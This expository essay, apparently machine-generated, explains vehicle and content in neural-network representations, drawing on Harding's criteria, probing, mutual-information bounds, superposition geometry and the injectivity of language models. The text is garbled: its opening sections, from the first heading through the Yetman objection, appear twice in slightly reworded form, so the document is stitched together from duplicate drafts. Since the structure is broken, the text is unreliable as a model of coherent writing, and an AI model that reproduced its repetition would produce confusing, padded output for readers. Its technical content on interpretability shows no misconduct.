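# Vehicle and content in neural networks: how one activation pattern can carry information about several properties

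## What are the vehicle and the content of a representation in a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The numbers a layer produces are its activations. Nobody chooses the activations by hand. Training adjusts the constants in the arithmetic until the network's outputs improve, and those constants determine the activations for any given input. Researchers who want to explain how a trained network does its job therefore look for representations among the activations. For instance, they might propose that some of the activations in a language model represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

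The vehicle of a representation is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what that state represents. If a network's activations represent the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, the activations are the vehicle and the grammatical number is the content. Philosophers first drew this distinction for brains and minds. It is useful for neural networks because vehicles and contents need not match one to one. The same pattern of activations can carry information about several properties of the input. This fact about the network is easy to confuse with a correlation in the data. Two properties of sentences may be correlated, so that one helps to predict the other, whether or not any network ever processes those sentences.

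A map illustrates the difference between vehicle and content. The philosopher Iwan Williams mentions this example in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for AI researchers. The printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The two have different properties, since a black line a fraction of a millimetre wide can represent a grey street ten metres wide. When somebody uses the map to find the station, the ink reflects light into their eye, and a different line in that place would have sent them down a different street. But explaining why they arrived also requires mentioning the streets, because the line helped only to the extent that it matched them.

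Frances Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the content as the task-relevant external condition that makes sense of how the vehicles affect one another.

Suppose a language model has processed the words "The keys on the table" and has to predict the next one. At some layer it has produced a few thousand numbers, which later layers multiply and add, giving "are" a higher probability than "is". We can describe all of this arithmetic without mentioning plurals. But someone who wants to explain why it keeps producing the right verb, for keys, cabinets and senators alike, will want to say that the numbers represent the subject as plural, which is a claim about their content.

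### Harding's setting

Jacqueline Harding makes this picture precise in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). A system S performs a task D, which consists of a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The system can be divided at any point into an upstream system before the division and a downstream system after it. The upstream system turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), a list of d real numbers, and the downstream system computes the output S(s) from h(s). In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the division might fall after the twelfth layer at the position of the last word. The upstream system is then everything below that point, and the downstream system is everything above it. The output is a probability for every possible next word or word fragment.

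Running the system on every input of the task yields the activation pattern, h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D}, one vector per input. Harding takes this whole pattern, and not the single vector, as the primary vehicle. A toy case shows why. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the task has four sentences:

| Input s | h(s) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | (0.9, 0.2) | singular |
| The dogs bark | (−0.8, 0.3) | plural |
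| The cat sleeps | (0.7, 0.4) | singular |
| The cats sleep | (−0.9, 0.1) | plural |

A single activation vector is informative only to someone who knows which vectors other inputs would produce. For example, nobody could infer grammatical number from (0.9, 0.2) alone, but comparing all four rows shows that a positive first number goes with a singular subject.

The last column of the table is what Harding calls a property, Z, a feature of the input with a finite set of possible labels. Z could also be the part of speech of a word or the sentiment of a sentence.

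### Probes, entropy and mutual information

Vectors with thousands of numbers are too large for researchers to find such rules by eye, so they train a probe, a small classifier that takes h(s) and predicts the label of Z. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, saves the vectors, trains the probe on some of the vector-label pairs and tests it on the rest, all without changing the network. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes weighted sums of the numbers in the vector and converts them into probabilities for the labels. In the toy case, a probe with a large weight on the first number and zero weight on the second classifies all four sentences correctly. Harding counts a probe as successful when its average loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to the true label) stays below some threshold on inputs not used in training.

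What does a successful probe establish? Harding's answer uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can nearly always guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Conditional entropy, H(Z|h), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once one has seen h. Mutual information is the difference:

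I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a lamp beside it shows red for heads and green for tails, but gives the wrong colour one time in ten. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. Afterwards, one face has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the lamp carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. The lamp is right 90% of the time but removes only about half of the uncertainty, so accuracy and information are different scales. A lamp that showed red or green at random would carry no information about the coin, and neither would one that was always red. A single activation vector is like the lamp that is always red, because a quantity with only one possible value has zero mutual information with anything.

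In a network, the subject's grammatical number (Z) takes the place of the coin, and the activations (h) take the place of the lamp. Nobody can compute I(Z;h) directly for vectors this large, but a probe gives a lower bound. A probe's average loss over the task's inputs can't be lower than H(Z|h), so H(Z) minus that loss can't exceed the mutual information. If half of the subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.6 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.4 bits about number. A probe that does badly may just be too simple, and in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that a property is missing.

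Mutual information also does not measure how hard the information is to extract. The signals that leave the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that the brain has to process them much further before a linear decoder could identify the object. Similarly, a sentence carries at least as much information about its own subject as any layer that a network computes from it. One reason to keep probes simple is that success with a linear probe shows that the information is both present and easy to extract.

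### Three criteria for representing

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, see nothing wrong with that as an engineering term. Harding wants the stronger notion that cognitive scientists use in explanations, which supports claims like "if the system had not represented Z, it would have failed the task". She takes three criteria from the philosophical literature. A pattern h(D) represents a property Z if the pattern bears information about Z (information), the system uses that information to perform the task (use), and a vector h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input (misrepresentation).

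Carrying information is a very weak condition for representation. Baker and colleagues mention green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the sunlight carries exactly as much information about the leaves. If carrying information were the same as representing, the leaves and the sunlight would represent each other.

The use criterion rules out information that makes no difference to what the system does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. A visitor uses the information about the streets to find the way but does not use the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets. As Barez and colleagues note, a layer in a network can likewise contain information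 left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect it as readily as information that is used. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

An example from Baker and colleagues helps show why misrepresentation matters. Someone puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eye, and at first reaches to the left for a cup that is on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But the flip destroys no information, because each position of the cup still produces a distinct signal. A measure of information is the same with the glasses on or off, so it cannot distinguish representing the cup's position correctly from misrepresenting it.

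Harding's example concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose researchers train it further to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if there is a difference between activations that carry no information about parts of speech and activations that usually do but here lead the downstream system to treat a noun as a verb. People want such explanations because much of the interest in the internals of language models comes from their failures.

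Harding offers the criteria as "building blocks" that philosophers with quite different theories of representation can fit into their own accounts, not as a theory in themselves. She declines to call them necessary and sufficient conditions, though she adds that people who build language models could in practice treat them roughly that way. The criteria also leave open whether networks represent anything. There may be no pattern in a given model that meets all three, in which case talk of what the model represents would be misleading.

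Yetman, whose conditions overlap heavily with Harding's, would drop the misrepresentation criterion. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly is as good as an accurate one for a driver who stays on the highways, while a driver who lines up a perfect map's compass rose backwards will reliably go wrong. Yetman therefore holds that accuracy and error explain nothing without an account of how the system uses the map. I think a fair reading of Harding weakens this objection, because she says only that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse, and the criterion requires only that error be possible.

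## What are the vehicle and the content of a representation in a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before it. The numbers a layer produces are its activations. Training adjusts the constants in the arithmetic until the outputs improve, and those constants determine the activations for any given input. Because nobody chooses the activations by hand, researchers who want to explain how a trained network does its job look for representations among them. For instance, they might propose that some of the activations in a language model represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

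The vehicle of a representation is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what that state represents. If a network's activations represent the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, the activations are the vehicle and the grammatical number is the content. Philosophers first drew this distinction for brains and minds. It is useful for neural networks because vehicles and contents need not correspond one to one, so the same pattern of activations can carry information about several properties of the input. This fact about the network is easy to confuse with a correlation in the data. Two properties of sentences can be correlated, so that one helps to predict the other, even if no network ever processes those sentences.

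A map is a good first example of vehicle and content, and the philosopher Iwan Williams mentions it in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for AI researchers. The printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The two can have very different properties, since a black line a fraction of a millimetre wide can represent a grey street ten metres wide. When somebody uses the map to find the station, the ink affects their route by reflecting light into their eyes, and a different line in that place would have sent them down a different street. But an explanation of why they arrived must also mention the streets, because the line helped only to the extent that it matched them.

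Frances Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the content as the task-relevant external condition that makes sense of how the vehicles affect one another.

Suppose a language model has processed the words "The keys on the table" and has to predict the next one. One of its layers produces a few thousand numbers, which later layers multiply and add, giving "are" a higher probability than "is". We can describe this arithmetic completely without mentioning plurals. But someone who wants to explain why it keeps producing the right verb, whether the subject is "keys", "cabinets" or "senators", will want to mention that the subject is plural, which means referring to the representation's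 content.

### Harding's setting

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) makes this picture precise. A system S performs a task D, which consists of a finite set of inputs and some measure of how good each output is. The system can be cut in two at any point. The part before the cut, the upstream system, turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), a list of d real numbers. The part after the cut, the downstream system, computes the output S(s) from h(s). In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the cut might fall after the twelfth layer at the position of the last word, and the output would be a probability for every possible next word or word fragment.

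Running the system on every input of the task yields the activation pattern, h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D}, one vector per input. Harding takes this whole pattern, and not the single vector, as the primary vehicle. A toy case shows why. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the task has four sentences:

| Input s | h(s) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | (0.9, 0.2) | singular |
| The dogs bark | (−0.8, 0.3) | plural |
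| The cat sleeps | (0.7, 0.4) | singular |
| The cats sleep | (−0.9, 0.1) | plural |

An activation vector is informative only to someone who knows what the vectors for other inputs would have been. A reader who sees only (0.9, 0.2) can't infer anything about grammatical number, but one who sees all four rows can tell that a positive first number goes with a singular subject.

The last column of the table lists the labels of a property, Z. Harding counts anything about the input that has a finite set of possible labels as a property, so Z could also be the part of speech of a word or the sentiment of a whole sentence.

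### Probes, entropy and mutual information

People can't spot such rules by eye in vectors with thousands of numbers, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes h(s) and predicts the label of Z. They run the network on labelled inputs, save the vectors, train the probe on some of the vector-label pairs and test it on the rest, without changing the network. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes weighted sums of the numbers in the vector and converts them into probabilities for the labels. In the toy case, a probe with a large weight on the first number and zero weight on the second classifies all four sentences correctly. Harding counts a probe as successful when its average loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to the true label) stays below some threshold on inputs not used in its training.

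To say what a successful probe establishes, Harding uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can nearly always guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Conditional entropy, H(Z|h), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once one has seen h. Mutual information is the difference:

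I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a lamp beside it shows red for heads and green for tails, but gives the wrong colour one time in ten. Before we look at the lamp, our uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. Afterwards, one face has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits, so the lamp carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. The lamp is right 90% of the time but removes only about half of the uncertainty, because accuracy and information are different scales. A lamp that flashed at random or was always red would carry no information. A single activation vector is like the lamp that is always red, because a quantity with only one possible value has zero mutual information with anything.

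In a network, the grammatical number of the subject takes the place of the coin, and the activations take the place of the lamp. Computing I(Z;h) directly is impractical for vectors of this size, but a probe gives a lower bound. A probe's average loss over the inputs of the task is never lower than H(Z|h), so H(Z) minus that loss never exceeds the true mutual information. If half of the subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.6 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.4 bits about number. A probe that performs badly may be too simple to extract the information, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that a property is missing.

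Mutual information also does not measure how hard the information is to extract. The signals that leave the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that the brain has to process them further before a linear decoder could identify the object. Similarly, a sentence carries at least as much information about its subject as any layer that a network computes from it, though the subject may be easier to decode from the layer. This is one reason to keep probes simple, since success with a linear probe shows that the information is both present and easy to extract.

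### Three criteria for representing

In machine learning, "representation" often means an intermediate activation, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this use as an engineering term. Harding wants the stronger notion that cognitive scientists use in explanations, which supports claims like "if the system had not represented Z, it would have failed the task". She takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern h(D) represents a property Z if the pattern bears information about Z (information), the system uses that information to perform the task (use), and a vector h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input (misrepresentation).

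Carrying information about something is a very weak condition for representing it. Baker and colleagues give the example of green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight. Mutual information is symmetric, so the sunlight carries just as much information about the leaves. If carrying information were the same as representing, the leaves and the sunlight would represent each other.

The use criterion rules out information that makes no difference to what the system does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. A visitor uses only the information about the streets to find the way, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that a layer can contain leftovers from earlier processing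 that no later layer uses, and a probe may find those as readily as information that later layers use. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

Another case from Baker and colleagues illustrates the misrepresentation criterion. Someone puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eye, and at first reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet the flip destroys no information, because each position still produces a distinct signal. A measure of information therefore has the same value with the glasses on and off, so it can't be used to identify the error.

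Harding's example concerns BERT, a language model from 2018. Suppose researchers have trained it further to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if activations that carry no information about parts of speech differ from activations that usually do, but here lead the downstream system to process a noun as a verb. People want this kind of explanation because much of the interest in language models' internals comes from the models' failures.

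Harding offers the criteria as "building blocks" that philosophers with quite different theories of representation can fit into their own accounts, not as a theory in themselves. She declines to call them necessary and sufficient conditions, though she adds that people who work on language models could in practice treat them roughly that way. The criteria also leave open whether networks represent anything. It could turn out that no pattern in a given model meets all three, and that talk of what the model represents was misleading.

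Yetman, whose conditions overlap heavily with Harding's, would drop the misrepresentation criterion. A map that is right only about Toronto's highways is as good as an accurate one for a driver who stays on the highways, and a driver who lines up a perfect map's compass rose backwards will reliably fail. On this view, accuracy and error explain nothing without an account of how the system uses the map. That seems right, but it only slightly weakens Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. Harding claims that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse, not that it always does.

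Yetman also objects that Harding judges representations only relative to a task. Owning a map of Toronto helps explain any trip across the city, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and Yetman thinks a representation in a network ought to be general in the same way. This is a fair objection about how much a representation should explain, but any account that starts from mutual information will still be relative to the chosen inputs, because the entropies depend on how often each label and each vector occur.

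### The word "feature"

Much of the research on neural networks uses the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an influential essay on image classifiers, calls features "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and says they correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Features in this sense are vehicles. But the essay also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and denies that it is responding to "some subtle shared feature" of cats and cars. Here "feature" means a property of the things in the picture, which is a content.

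In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly use "feature" for the content of a representation, writing of "features of the input". They consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively adopt the third. But they are inconsistent when they give curve detectors as an example of a feature, because the detector is a neuron and the property it responds to is the curve.

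Researchers had not agreed on what "feature" means by 2026. Barez and colleagues use "concept" for the unit of information and "feature" for a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the concept and causally affects it. This definition comes close to including Harding's information and use criteria. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) instead defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. Even researchers who use the word for something inside the network disagree about what that is, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the candidates.

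Williams and colleagues argue that sliding between vehicle and content conflates two lines of research. In one, researchers ask what contents a model has learned to represent, such as whether a classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, or whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only which words tend to occur together. In the other, they ask what the vehicles are, including whether they correspond to single neurons or to directions across many neurons, and which layer they are in. Answering one question can leave the other open. For example, a researcher may have found the direction that drives a classifier's "dog" output without knowing whether it represents dogs or fluffy-looking things.

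The ambiguity of "feature" causes the most trouble when people count features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that stored five features in two dimensions. If features are neurons, this is a contradiction. If they are properties of the input, the result shows that a two-dimensional vehicle can carry information about five properties. If they are directions, the description is also true, but we still have to decide whether five directions in one plane are five vehicles or one.

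## When does one activation pattern carry information about two properties?

An activation pattern carries information about two properties when knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about each. The properties can be unrelated. Harding mentions the case of a semantic property and an uncorrelated syntactic one.

Suppose the syntactic property is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the semantic property is whether the sentence's sentiment is positive or negative. If all four combinations occur equally often in the task, knowing the subject's number doesn't help predict the sentiment, so the mutual information between the two properties is zero.

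### Two units

Suppose a layer has two units, so its activation vector has two numbers. The first number is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The second is 1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative.

| Input s | Subject | Sentiment | h(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child sings beautifully | singular | positive | (1, 1) |
| The child sings terribly | singular | negative | (1, −1) |
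| The children sing beautifully | plural | positive | (−1, 1) |
| The children sing terribly | plural | negative | (−1, −1) |

Our uncertainty about each property is 1 bit before we see the vector and zero afterwards, so I(number; h) and I(sentiment; h) are both 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The vector can carry information about both properties without giving each its own unit. If we rotate the four points by 45 degrees, they move to (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), in the order of the table. The first unit is now 0 for both "The child sings beautifully" and "The children sing terribly", which differ in number and in sentiment. It therefore determines both properties half of the time and gives no information about either one on its own the other half. On average, it carries half a bit about each property, and so does the second unit. The whole vector still carries one full bit about each,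 because the sum of the two units is positive exactly when the subject is singular, and the second minus the first is positive exactly when the sentiment is positive.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation like this to show that neurons can respond to several properties even when the directions for those properties aren't crowded together. The directions for number and sentiment are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original code. The vector as a whole carries the information, whether or not the two directions count as two vehicles.

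### One unit

A single unit can also carry information about two properties. For example, its value could be h = 2a + b, where a is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and b is 1 for positive sentiment and 0 for negative.

| Subject | Sentiment | h = 2a + b |
|---|---|---|
| singular | negative | 0 |
| singular | positive | 1 |
| plural | negative | 2 |
| plural | positive | 3 |

The four values of h are all different, so h determines both properties and again carries one bit about each. Grammatical number is easier to read from h than sentiment, though. A threshold at 1.5 separates singular from plural, but sentiment alternates as h increases, so the best single threshold for it gets only three of the four cases right.

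A non-linear decoder has no trouble. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two ReLUs recover a, and subtraction then gives b:

a = ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2)

b = h − 2a

For h = 3, the first line gives 2 − 1 = 1 and the second gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the subject is plural and the sentiment is positive.

The best linear probe for sentiment raises the probability of "positive" gradually, from about 0.20 at h = 0 to 0.80 at h = 3, and has an average loss of 0.85 bits. A researcher who tried only linear probes could therefore show only that the unit carries at least 0.15 bits about sentiment, although it carries 1 bit.

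We can add a third property with 4c + 2a + b, and keep going to a tenth in the same way. Shi and colleagues point out that a layer's width alone doesn't set a limit on how many messages it can distinguish, because the limit also depends on how precise the activations are.

### Why a probe's loss gives a lower bound

The step from a loss of 0.85 bits to at least 0.15 bits of information works for any probe. Let p(z|h) be the true probability of label z given the activations, and q(z|h) the probability that the probe assigns to it. The probe's loss on one input is −log₂ q for the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the average loss into two parts:

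average loss = H(Z|h) + KL(p‖q)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for someone who uses the activations perfectly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the probe's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is never negative, because no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. This is why the average loss can't fall below H(Z|h), which gives the bound:

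I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

The lamp that shows the right colour nine times in ten illustrates the bound. It carries 0.53 bits about the coin. A probe that gives 90% to the face matching the colour has a loss of 0.47 bits. Subtracting this from the coin's 1 bit of entropy gives 0.53 bits, so the bound is exact. The estimate falls to 0.36 bits if the probe is underconfident and gives 70% (a loss of 0.64 bits), and to 0.32 bits if it is overconfident and gives 99% (a loss of 0.68 bits). Any error in the probe's probabilities makes the estimate too low.

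In practice, the estimate can err in the other direction, because researchers compute the average loss on a finite test set, and it may come out too low by chance.

The bound is less useful for comparing layers. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), whose proof Harding cites, write the loss as H(Z) − I(Z;h) + KL(p‖q) in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They note that a low loss can come from either a high I(Z;h) or a low KL(p‖q). Suppose H(Z) is 1 bit. One layer carries 0.8 bits about Z, but the probe fits it poorly, with a divergence of 0.4, so the loss is 0.6. Another layer carries only 0.6 bits, but its loss is lower, at 0.5, because the probe fits it well, with a divergence of 0.1.

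Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. This is right for estimating mutual information. But someone who wants to know what the rest of the network can easily extract from a layer has good reason to restrict the probe.

### Information relative to a decoder

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that restriction into the measure itself. They choose a family V of permitted decoders and replace each entropy with the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family can reach:

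I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

If V contains every possible decoder, this quantity is ordinary mutual information, and the single unit carries 1 bit about number and 1 bit about sentiment. If V contains only linear probes, the unit still carries 1 bit about number but only 0.15 bits about sentiment.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, intercepted coded messages carry a great deal of information, in Shannon's sense, about the enemy's plans, but that information is useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decryption adds usable information without adding mutual information. Similarly, a layer that computes b from 2a + b raises the information about b available to a linear decoder from 0.15 bits to 1 bit.

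A small experiment on chess shows how easy it is to read too much into such a comparison. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) trained a network to predict which piece an expert would move next, and then trained other models to read different facts about the board from its activations. Allen's definitions allow one set of neurons to denote several properties, each with its own threshold for how well a model must perform. A linear model correctly predicted whether White was ahead in material for 77% of new positions, and two non-linear models did so for 81%. Allen counts 77% as high accuracy, but White was ahead in 76% of the positions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have done nearly as well. The linear result is therefore almost no evidence that the activations carry this information, though the non-linear models did extract some.

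A single vector taken alone has no mutual information with anything. In a related argument, Harding says that we can talk about the information in one vector only if we specify both the pattern it belongs to and a way of decoding that pattern. For example, the value 2 in the one-unit case goes with a plural subject and negative sentiment, but in a network whose unit computed a + 2b, the same value would go with a singular subject and positive sentiment.

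Harding therefore defines the information that h(s) bears about Z relative to a probe g as the negative entropy of the probe's output, −H(g(h(s))). For a property with two labels, this ranges from −1 bit, when the probe gives each label a probability of 0.5, to 0, when it gives one label a probability of 1. The information that h = 2 bears about sentiment is −0.96 bits relative to the best linear probe, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.61, and 0 bits relative to the ReLU decoder.

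The definition measures how certain the probe is, not whether it is correct. At h = 2 the linear probe favors positive sentiment even though the sentiment is negative, and a probe that was certain and wrong would still score 0. Harding needs the definition to work this way because a vector that misrepresents a property must still carry information about that property in some sense.

The most important decoder is the downstream system. Researchers know all of its arithmetic but not how that arithmetic handles number or sentiment, so Harding treats successful probes as stand-ins for the system. She suggests considering only linear probes, and only the smallest that succeed, though she regards both restrictions as open to revision. The one-unit case supports keeping them open, since linear probes would largely miss the sentiment there, even though two ReLU units in the next layer could recover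 it.

### Three properties in two dimensions

A network could pack several properties into the digits of one number, but researchers more often suppose that networks represent properties as directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) formalises the linear representation hypothesis, under which each property has a fixed vector and the activation vector is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its property's value. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, so a layer that stores more than d properties this way must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

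The smallest interesting case has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Let a third property be whether the sentence is a question, and give each property a vector of length 1:

- plural: (1, 0)
- positive: (−0.5, 0.87)
- question: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a property, a decoder takes the dot product of h(s) with that property's vector, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If "plural" is a sentence's only property, h(s) is (1, 0). The reading for "plural" is then 1, which is correct, but the reading for "positive" is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, when it should be 0. This error is called interference. Garg and colleagues call interference negative when the presence of one property lowers the reading for another, as it does here, and positive when it raises that reading.

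| Properties present | h(s) | Reading for plural | Reading for positive | Reading for question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plural | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| plural, positive | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one property is present, a ReLU changes both −0.5 readings to 0, so all three readings are correct. When two are present, their readings fall to 0.5, but a threshold at 0.25 still gives the right labels. When all three are present, the vectors sum to zero. Shi and colleagues, who work through the same geometry, note that no decoder can then distinguish the sentence from one with none of the properties.

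How much this ambiguity matters depends on how often it occurs. Suppose each property is present in half of the sentences, independently of the others. A quarter of the sentences then produce (0, 0), which leaves each property equally likely to be present or absent, so the pattern carries 0.75 bits about each property instead of 1. If each property is present in only 5% of sentences, all three occur together about once in 8,000 sentences, and the pattern carries more than 99% of the information it could. Superposition therefore works better for properties that are usually absent, such as a reference to Martin Luther King (an example from Elhage and colleagues), than for common ones such as plural subjects.

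The answer also depends on the decoder. If the three properties are independent and equally common, the best linear decoder explains two-thirds of the variance in each, however rare they are, while the ReLU decoder's share approaches 100% as they become rarer. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines superposition as non-linear when a non-linear decoder can recover a property to the required accuracy but a linear one can't.

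A decoder can sometimes read properties stored along overlapping directions without interference, because it can read a property along a different direction from the one that stores it. Suppose a layer stores only two properties, along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. A decoder can read the first property with the vector (1, −0.75), whose dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (0.6, 0.8) is 0. Garg and colleagues make this point with a pair of properties, "cat" and "happy". To avoid interference, the vector for reading one property must be at right angles to the vectors that store the others. This is impossible with three directions in a plane, because no nonzero vector in the plane is at right angles to two different directions.

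With three directions in two dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.5. In general, if n vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). This is the Welch bound. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it is only 0.03. Wide layers can therefore hold many more properties than they have dimensions, with little interference between any two properties. Subtracting a small constant before the ReLU removes slight positive interference, but it also lowers the correct readings a little.

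In wide layers, interference from many properties adds up, which makes each one harder to read. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs if a decoder must read every property correctly, whichever k of them are present at once. For a linear decoder the number grows roughly with k², so doubling k requires about four times the width. For a non-linear decoder it grows roughly with k. In both cases the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of properties stored, which is why a layer can hold so many. The k² result applies to the worst case, in which all the interference adds in the same direction. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that growth in proportion to k is enough even for a linear decoder, if it only has to succeed with high probability on a given input. That weaker requirement is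 arguably closer to what a language model needs.

### Why layers carry information about almost everything

We have designed each code so far to carry certain properties, but a real language model doesn't need such design. If no two inputs produce the same activations, then the activations h determine the input, and therefore every property that depends only on the input. For any such property Z, H(Z|h) is zero, so I(Z;h) equals H(Z), its maximum.

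Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT maps different sentences to different embeddings, because two vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to coincide exactly. They concluded that BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models map different texts to different activations. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models, found no two texts with the same activations, and wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the hidden states determine the input, and the remaining difficulty is computing it. In a model that reads from left to right, however, the vector at a given word depends only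 on the text up to that word.

This makes mutual information very weak evidence of representation. The activations after "The children sing terribly" carry complete information about number, sentiment, and whether the sentence has an even number of letters. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also covers networks with random initial weights, so a network carries full information about sentiment before any training.

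A successful probe is better evidence than that, because it has to work on new inputs and researchers can limit its complexity. A linear probe would probably not find the parity of the letter count. But a probe can still succeed for uninteresting reasons. Most of what a probe learns about parts of speech may come from the identity of the word. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with word vectors that ignore context, and found more information about parts of speech in BERT for only five of eleven languages. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used synthetic data to control which properties a task required. Probes extracted properties with high accuracy even when the task did not require them.

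Shi and colleagues rank claims about a property by how much evidence each claim needs. The weakest claim is that some decoder predicts the property better with the activations than without them. The next is that a decoder of a specified kind predicts the property accurately. Probes can support both claims, but not the much stronger claim that the network uses the property.

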